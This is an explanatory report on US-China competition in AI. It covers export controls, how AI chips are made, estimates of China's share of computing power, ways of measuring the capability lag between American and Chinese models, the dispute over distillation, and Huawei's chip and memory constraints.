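# US-China technology competition and whether the American lead can last

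## What the two countries are competing over

The United States and China are the world's two largest economies and its two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). They compete over several technologies, including biotechnology and clean energy, but AI and the computer chips it runs on have become the main focus. As of late 2026, American companies have the most capable models and a much larger share of AI computing power. Since 2022, the US government has tried to preserve that lead through technology denial, which means stopping a rival from obtaining a technology. It does this with export controls, laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or require a licence to do so. China has responded by spending heavily on a domestic chip industry and restricting exports of raw materials that chipmakers elsewhere need.

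### Training and running a model

Chatbots and coding agents run on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the network makes a prediction, such as the next word of a text, and an algorithm compares it with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, which uses fewer chips but more human labour, refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. Once the model is trained, each question from a user requires further computation, called inference. Newer models need much more of it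 because they write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer.

Training and running an AI model both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and the capacity to do them is called compute. More compute has reliably produced better models. *Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that the compute behind frontier models (those among the most capable at a given date) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 10,000 Nvidia chips, according to an estimate in *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The largest known data centre today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Analysts use this unit to compare different chips by total computing power, and one unit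 equals the power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists computing power alongside data, algorithms and human talent as an ingredient of AI, and explains why governments have focused on controlling chips. Once an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it for almost nothing. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can exclude everyone else, two users cannot use the same capacity at once, and an inspector can count how many a firm owns. Running models also uses more chips in total than training them does; Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90 percent of its AI workload. A chip shortage therefore limits a country's ability both to build a model and to serve it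 to millions of people.

Finished AI models are easier to copy than chips. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Distillation is cheap, but because it requires a stronger model, it helps followers keep up and does little to put them ahead.

### How an AI chip comes about

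An ordinary processor carries out its instructions largely one after another, while AI chips do thousands of calculations at once, which suits neural networks. Many AI chips descend from the graphics processors used for video games. Older or general-purpose chips can do the same job, but at tens to thousands of times the cost, according to *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Losing access to the newest chips therefore hurts a country even if it has plenty of older ones.

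Making a chip begins with design. Nvidia's chips accounted for over 66 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, but the company leaves manufacturing to others. Its engineers spend a year or more turning a list of requirements into a blueprint of the circuit. They tailor it to one manufacturer's specific process, so Nvidia cannot simply move a finished design to another factory.

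TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes nearly all leading AI chips. It starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across, lays a film of material on it and coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects the pattern of one layer of the circuit onto the coating. The factory etches away the material underneath wherever the pattern leaves gaps, then begins the next layer. There are hundreds of such steps, and a contaminant or a slight misalignment in any of them can ruin a chip. The cost of each good chip depends heavily on the yield, the share of chips that come out without defects.

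Printing the finest patterns on chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Older machines use light of 193 nanometres. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV lithography machines. A factory without EUV can still print quite fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with the older light. Chinese factories do this, and in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) said that it results in a much lower yield and a higher cost per chip.

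An AI chip also needs memory that can keep pace with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's supply and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in one package. Epoch AI judged HBM to be perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025.

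Manufacturers label their processes with a length, such as "7-nanometre", and these labels often appear in arguments about what China can make, though they no longer measure anything on the chip. For decades the figure matched two real dimensions, and each generation shrank both by about 30 percent. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly one half, the same area of silicon then held twice as many transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. According to Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, the match broke down in the mid-1990s. When Intel brought out its "22-nanometre" transistors in 2011, the two dimensions measured 26 and 40 nanometres. The industry kept the naming habit, and "7-nanometre" now means a generation of manufacturing that reached volume production in 2018 and packs about 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. Later generations are called 5, 3 and 2. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre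 chips without EUV, the technology in ASML's best machines, so a factory that cannot buy those machines can still aim at that level. In 2023 a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip appeared in a Huawei phone.

### Five leads that can move separately

Talk of American "supremacy" in AI conflates at least five advantages: the best models, the most compute, the ability to make the chips, the strongest researchers, and the widest use of AI.

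The United States leads in AI models, though by a disputed margin. Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind in April 2026. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said in the Brookings podcast discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that the gap might be three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asks. The gap in compute spending is clearer. Chan noted that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, among the largest AI companies in China, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years.

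The United States controls only part of the chipmaking supply chain. Nvidia and most other leading chip designers are American, but the best AI chips are made mainly in Taiwan, the EUV lithography machines come from the Netherlands, and two of the three big memory makers are Korean. The American lead in compute therefore depends largely on access to what friendly countries make. China is trying to build the entire chain at home. In the Brookings discussion, Chan doubted that any country had ever done this.

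Researchers are the hardest of the five to measure because there is no simple count, as there is for chips. According to an analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, cited in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States. Many of them go on to work in America, though the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. This evidence suggests that America's strength lies in attracting people educated in other countries, and that it could fade even if American universities don't decline.

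Chinese AI models perform less well than the best American ones, but they have passed American models in downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight and cost little to run, and by Chan's account they have overtaken Meta's Llama, once the standard choice among open models. The American company Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the model fast, capable and inexpensive. Edelman said that other American companies admit in private that they use Chinese models too, uneasily, because a Chinese model may cost them 5 percent of what an American one does.

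Even the leader in "widest use" depends on whether use is measured by downloads or revenue. American firms are well ahead on revenue. Ostrovsky pointed out that OpenAI alone had passed $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, close to the $22 billion of Alibaba's whole cloud division, of which Qwen is a minor part. In robotics, Chan expects faster innovation from China, which has the largest supply chain for robot parts and the most factories in which to test robots.

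The five leads affect one another, usually with a delay. More compute yields better models, and competitors then gain some of that improvement through distillation. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, by Chan's figures, and has power to spare for data centres, while American developers wait for grid connections. That advantage does China limited good at present because it lacks the chips to use the power, but it would matter a great deal if China got them.

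### From the 2014 fund to the controls of October 2022

China's efforts to build a chip industry go back decades. In 2014 its government set out to become a world leader in every major segment of the industry by 2030, and founded a national investment fund with about 139 billion yuan, a little over $20 billion, to help pay for it. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published the following year, set similar goals for robots, aircraft, electric cars and other goods, and called for China to produce 70 percent of its core components and materials domestically by 2025. American officials came to see the plan as an effort to displace American firms.

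The dependence that worried Beijing soon proved real. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE had broken US sanctions on Iran and, the department found, lied about disciplining the staff responsible. Within weeks ZTE halted its main operations. The department lifted the ban that July, after the company agreed to a $1 billion fine and outside supervision. In May 2019 the United States forbade American companies to sell to Huawei, a much larger firm, without a licence. In 2020 it extended the rule to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. The first Trump administration also kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China.

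On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration moved from restricting particular companies to restricting a whole country's access to advanced computing. It prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and put strict controls on the equipment for making them. Chan credits these two waves of restrictions with making self-sufficiency in chips a priority for Chinese policymakers. But the plan and the fund of 2014 came before either wave, so it is hard to tell how much of the present Chinese effort would have happened without the restrictions.

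### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave the reasoning behind the October rules three weeks earlier, on 16 September 2022, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). The United States had followed a "sliding scale" approach, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Sullivan said this approach no longer suited the times, and that the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies that underlie many others, such as the most advanced processors and memory chips.

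On a sliding scale, the technology that the rival may buy improves along with the leader's own. If each generation of chips doubles in performance, a rival two generations behind always has chips a quarter as good as the best. If the leader instead sets a fixed ceiling, the gap widens as chips improve. According to Epoch AI, the performance of AI chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. At that rate, after five years the rival would be buying chips with about a tenth of the performance of the best ones, unless it had learned to make better ones itself.

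Denial was one of four pillars in the speech, alongside public investment in science, cooperation with allies, and talent. Sullivan called America's ability to attract the world's best scientists and engineers an advantage "that's ours to lose". Sullivan also said that the export controls imposed on Russia earlier that year had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and concluded that controls can harm an adversary and weaken its forces over time, as well as keep technology out of its hands.

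American policy has followed the new aim unevenly. The government tightened the chip rules in 2023 and extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a model Nvidia sold specifically in China. It partly relaxed the rules later that year, and in January 2026 it announced terms on which Chinese firms could buy the more powerful H200.

"As large as possible" doesn't specify how large a lead the United States wants. In a later essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan wrote that Americans had long assumed their lead to be durable, perhaps even self-sustaining, and that Washington now needs "a clear definition of success". Such a definition would have to settle what kind of lead the country wants, how large, for how long and what it would give up to keep it. Analysts differ on the kind. Chan thinks the United States should stay in front in narrow areas such as cyber capabilities, while Edelman considers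 the spread of AI through the economy the more important question for national strategy. A six-month lead could be decisive if AI systems soon speed up their own development, but would matter little if the gains come from a decade of installing AI in factories and hospitals. The time horizon matters because controls that hold China back in 2026 may also drive it to make its own chips, leaving the United States with less influence in 2035. Efforts to preserve the lead can also weaken it, when American chipmakers lose the Chinese sales that help pay for their research or when a Chinese student who would have stayed in California goes home.

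## How far American AI models are ahead

Published estimates of the American lead in AI models run from a few weeks to more than a year. Analysts have tested different models on different dates, and they disagree about what counts as a lead.

### Turning test scores into months

Most analysts express the lead as a capability lag, the time between one country reaching a level of AI performance and the other matching it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current performance, and the forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current performance. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking because anyone can check them against past results, whereas forward-looking figures are forecasts.

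To compare models that came out years apart and took different tests, evaluators borrow a method from school examinations called item response theory. It assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the recorded results, which puts every model on one scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies a version of this to dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models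 that reason at length before answering.

Chinese and American models seldom have exactly the same score, so there is more than one way to convert a gap in points into months. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has 151.6 points. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 that November. The American frontier therefore passed K2.6's level between five and eight and a half months before K2.6 came out. An analyst can report that range, pick one end of it, or draw smooth trend lines through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart.

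### Four to eight months on broad tests

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. These figures cover models released up to December 2025.

For 2026, Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a fair stand-in for comparing China with the United States. Between January and May, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so a follower improving at the same pace would take about seven months to reach the leaders' current level, even though the leaders had passed the follower's level only four months earlier.

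The US government evaluates AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had reported results roughly equal to those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old, but on CAISI's tests V4 Pro performed like GPT-5. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, both scored 96 percent on a public set of problems from a Princeton mathematics contest. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and the questions may end up in its training data by accident. Private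 tests largely prevent both problems. CAISI is hardly neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, but it committed to its list of tests in advance.

On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

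The next strong Chinese model came closer to the American ones. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched GPT-5.2, then six months old, in overall performance and Opus 4.6, then four months old, on cyberattack tasks. Z.ai had placed its coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would imply a lag of at most two months, but it did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had run 70 tests of specific cyber skills, on which GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

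### Kimi K3 and its successor

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, nearly twice as many as V4 Pro. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day, and Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported analysts' view that K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the model-ranking site Arena, said Chinese open models had once been six to nine months behind and might now be two or three. The same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive put the company's lead over Chinese rivals at six to 12 months. Bloomberg reported both remarks, which Guancha's *中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026) relayed in Chinese.

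Independent tests of K3 support both. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on its Intelligence Index with 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59, both released within the previous six weeks. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from this index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months from an estimate of K3's score on Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of the weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model uses software over many steps, and K3 is strong at these. Epoch's method accounts for how hard each benchmark is, and K3 did poorly on some of the hardest. If past trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on Epoch's.

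Results vary even more between individual fields. The Decoder reported that K3 was the first Chinese model to top a ranking of web-page code based on people's preferences. It solved about 39 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 percent. UK AISI and CAISI, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), ranked K3 above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. K3 got, on average, a little over halfway through a simulated attack on a company network, while the American models got nearly to the end.

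All these comparisons use models available to the testers, but American companies had stronger ones that were not widely available. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February 2026, and the company released it to a limited group of organisations in April. scaling01 estimated its score on Epoch's index at 161, against about 155.5 for K3, and projected that Chinese models would reach 161 around March 2027, a lag of 11 months with a plausible range of nine to 14. scaling01 also argues that American laboratories spend longer on safety tests before a release, which could hide another month of their lead.

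In October Moonshot followed with K3.1 Pro, which *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes as a further-trained version of K3. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. By 4 December it was 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Artificial Analysis revises its tests, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale, but American companies had also released newer models in between. A comparison made just after a release will usually overstate the position of the country that released the model.

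### What a gap of 2.7 percent means

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* gave a figure that seems to contradict the lags of four to eight months: the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent. The models' scores were 1,503 and 1,464, and they came from Arena, where users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo scores, a system devised for ranking chess players. On the standard Elo formula, a model that leads by d points wins a share of comparisons equal to

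1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 39 points means that users preferred the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

Expressing those 39 points as 2.7 percent adds no information, because an Elo scale has no natural zero. Only differences between scores affect the predicted votes. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, these two would be 2,503 and 2,464, and the percentage gap would fall to 1.6 percent, though users would vote as before.

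An eight-month lag and a 56 percent win rate can also describe the same pair of models. Many people ask chatbots for things that both models do well, such as a polite email or a summary, so they vote based on style. The difference is clearer on a hard programming task that only one model finishes. CAISI's 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 has the same mathematical form as Arena's 39-point gap, but it reflects the odds of solving a task rather than pleasing a reader.

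Other percentages in the news need similar care. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent. A fall over time in one such series is some evidence that China is catching up. But even a plain share of tasks solved, which has a true zero, depends on how hard the tasks are. V4 Pro, for example, tied with GPT-5.5 in mathematics but had a 34-point deficit on PortBench. None of these figures can be converted into months without a record of how fast the leader's score has been rising.

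### Staying close with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In the essay's account, companies with so much less to spend on compute can stay within months of the leaders mainly by copying methods and learning from the leaders' models.

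Methods spread because researchers publish, talk and change jobs, and because a successful product shows others that an approach works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in late 2024, and several competitors had their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 used perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute, though Epoch calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess. Better algorithms and data also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance, so matching last year's best models takes much less than matching this year's.

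A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving its own models in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything. The leaders can also read what DeepSeek publishes. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods helps the poorer laboratories much more than the richer ones.

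Distillation benefits followers more clearly. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 by training several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on R1's output. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6. One with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9, so a small model can learn only part of what the original can do. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, can be enough for distillation. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and by more for narrow skills.

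### A rough calculation of the lag

Simple arithmetic shows how a compute gap turns into a delay. Suppose that the leader's training compute multiplies by G every year and that the follower always has 1/R as much. The follower reaches the leader's present amount after L years, where G^L = R, so

L = ln R / ln G.

With illustrative inputs of a tenth of the compute (R = 10) and fourfold annual growth (G = 4), the lag is ln 10 / ln 4 = 1.66 years, or about 20 months. If better algorithms also make each unit of compute three times as effective every year for both sides, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the lag falls to ln 10 / ln 12, or about 11 months. With the fivefold annual growth in compute that Epoch AI reports since 2020, the two lags would be about 17 and 10 months.

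The lags measured on broad tests in 2026 were shorter, at roughly four to eight months. At twelvefold annual growth, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.3-fold gap in effective compute, and an eight-month lag to a 5.2-fold gap. Chinese developers are therefore performing as if they had between a fifth and almost half of the leaders' effective compute, when their actual share may be nearer a tenth. On Epoch's several-fold estimate, distillation could account for all of this difference, which is a factor of about two to four. The compute gap may also have been smaller in the particular training runs than in company budgets, or the tests may make Chinese models look closer to the leaders than they are.

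Because the formula uses logarithms, the lag responds slowly to changes in the compute gap. If the American advantage doubled from tenfold to twentyfold, the lag in this example would grow by only 3.3 months, and a sale of chips that halved the advantage would shorten it by the same amount. Doubling the lag would require a hundredfold advantage. But each month of lag represents more capability when progress is faster. Models without the new reasoning methods gained about 6 points a year on Epoch's index, so a seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points. At the present rate of 14 points a year, it equals about 8.

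The formula gives a steady lag when the ratio of compute is steady, and Epoch AI says this is probably why the capability gap had changed little by April 2026. It expected the compute gap to widen in the near term as American companies built larger data centres, and quoted Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, who said the gap might "actually" be widening. K3, released three months later, weakens that forecast but does not refute it, because one strong release can depart from a trend temporarily.

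### The dispute over distillation

By early 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Three US security agencies followed on 8 September 2026 with an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models' outputs to build competing ones.

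Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a Reuters report from November 2026. The technique is indeed standard. OpenAI distills its "mini" models from its larger ones, and the American open model Olmo 3 also relied partly on distillation. The American complaint is about permission. OpenAI may train on its own models' answers, but a competitor that does so violates OpenAI's terms and benefits from expensive research without paying for it.

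Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed US official said that Washington regards it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. scaling01 looked for a date when distillation might have begun on a large scale and found that Moonshot and Z.ai had been improving faster than American laboratories on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. Heavy distillation would produce that pattern, but so would the general ease of following a path that others have cleared, or deliberate training for the well-known skills that the index covers. The analysis also singled out the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI adds that imitation alone is unlikely to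 produce broad reasoning ability. For that, a developer usually has to spend its own compute letting its model practise on many tasks and learn from its mistakes.

Better evidence may come as American companies restrict access to their models. A model that they keep to themselves, or sell only to selected customers, is much harder to distil. If the official is right, the lag should grow as more of the best models are restricted. If Chinese developers keep pace anyway, distillation was probably never the main reason they kept up.

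## Who holds AI computing power and what China can make

China has about 5 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, depending on which chips analysts count. Its share of new production is smaller. In 2026, Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will probably produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

### Why the estimates run from 5 to 15 percent

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the combined computing power of the leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25 percent, and Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent. To get these figures, Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, then divides them among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' reports and its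 own study of large data centres.

China's 5 percent consists of the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese designers, and chips in other countries that Chinese firms rent. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks only ownership, and owners and users often differ. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent almost all the compute they use.

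*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, includes everything that Epoch AI leaves out. It estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14 percent of a world total of 20 million.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Running total as a share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 2% |
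| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 6% |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 200,000 | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 14% |

The first two rows cover nearly the same chips as Epoch AI's estimate and give nearly the same share. Rented chips account for most of the difference. They are the hardest to count, and ChinaTalk's range for them is 600,000 to 1.8 million. Whether to include them depends on the question. A Chinese company can use a rented chip in Malaysia, but the United States can try to cut off that access, which it cannot do for a chip in China.

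Another approach is to add up known data centres instead of chip sales. The count depends on what analysts can find, and China discloses little. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data this way and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to track where chips end up, regardless of who owns them. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's figures give China a similar share, 9 percent, before counting rented chips. Customs data can also reveal some smuggling, because a server that left another country illegally may still appear in Chinese import records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports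 to China.

All these shares are measured in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a chip's arithmetic speed but not its memory. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory. ChinaTalk counts each as 0.15 of an H100, although the H20 may be better than an H100 at answering users' questions. China therefore probably has a larger share of the world's capacity to run models than of its capacity to train them.

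### Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia

Satellite photographs can help check these totals. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus that is among the largest AI sites in China. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the number and size of a building's cooling units roughly indicate how much power the chips inside can draw. Four finished buildings at Horinger had enough cooling for 286 megawatts. Moving fan blades leave coloured smears in the images, and these suggested that the cooling was running at some of the buildings. Cottier and Bye concluded that three were in operation.

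They then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were available when each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's best model of 2025, and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these chips provide as much compute as about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7 percent of the compute that Cottier and Bye attribute to Colossus 2, the largest American site. Only two of the other Chinese data centres they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

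New data centres in China will not quickly change who holds AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at another data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). A 950DT does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, so this cluster would provide roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents. It would use about half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

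### SMIC and the share of usable chips

Huawei has depended increasingly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, since US rules cut it off from TSMC. SMIC has no EUV machines. Its densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. In a report on Huawei's plans, Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before 2030. TSMC will keep improving too, so its twofold advantage in density should last.

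SMIC also has to throw away many of the chips it makes. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one than a small chip. If a process leaves D defects per square millimetre and a chip has an area of A, the share of usable chips is roughly

Y = e^(−D × A).

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor, for which it assumes a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work.

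This probably explains why the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, has less processing power than the 910C it succeeds. The 910C combines two pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres for the 950. If Epoch AI's assumption about defects is right, this raises the yield from 18 to 35 percent. Huawei could use larger dies in the 910C partly because TSMC had made many of them, in breach of US rules.

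Analysts disagree about whether manufacturing is China's main problem. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that manufacturing was the main problem, and cited a plan to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below far higher, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million dies. A wafer holds about 140 of these dies, and at a yield of 35 percent about 50 of them work. Huawei would then need roughly 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month. This is twice the annual output in Chan's testimony but only 6 percent of SemiAnalysis's estimate. Phones and other companies' AI chips need wafers as well, so Chan's figure is hard to reconcile with the number of chips Huawei is shipping.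 If SemiAnalysis is right, SMIC can make many more dies than Huawei can turn into finished chips, even at a poor yield.

### Memory from CXMT

Huawei lacks the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with those dies. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, had barely begun to make it at the start of 2026. Before US restrictions on HBM took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

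Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce that year, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. The old stockpile supplies most of the memory for another 430,000, and smuggled stacks supply 80,000. Instead of HBM, the other half probably use a slower type of memory that China can make in quantity.

Huawei can sell chips with slow memory because a model answers a question in two stages. It first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token. Huawei designed the 950PR, a version of the 950 with slower memory, for the first stage and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles the second. This split suggests that the supply of HBM limits Huawei more than the supply of dies. If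 dies were scarcer, Huawei would have little reason to put so many of them in chips with slow memory.

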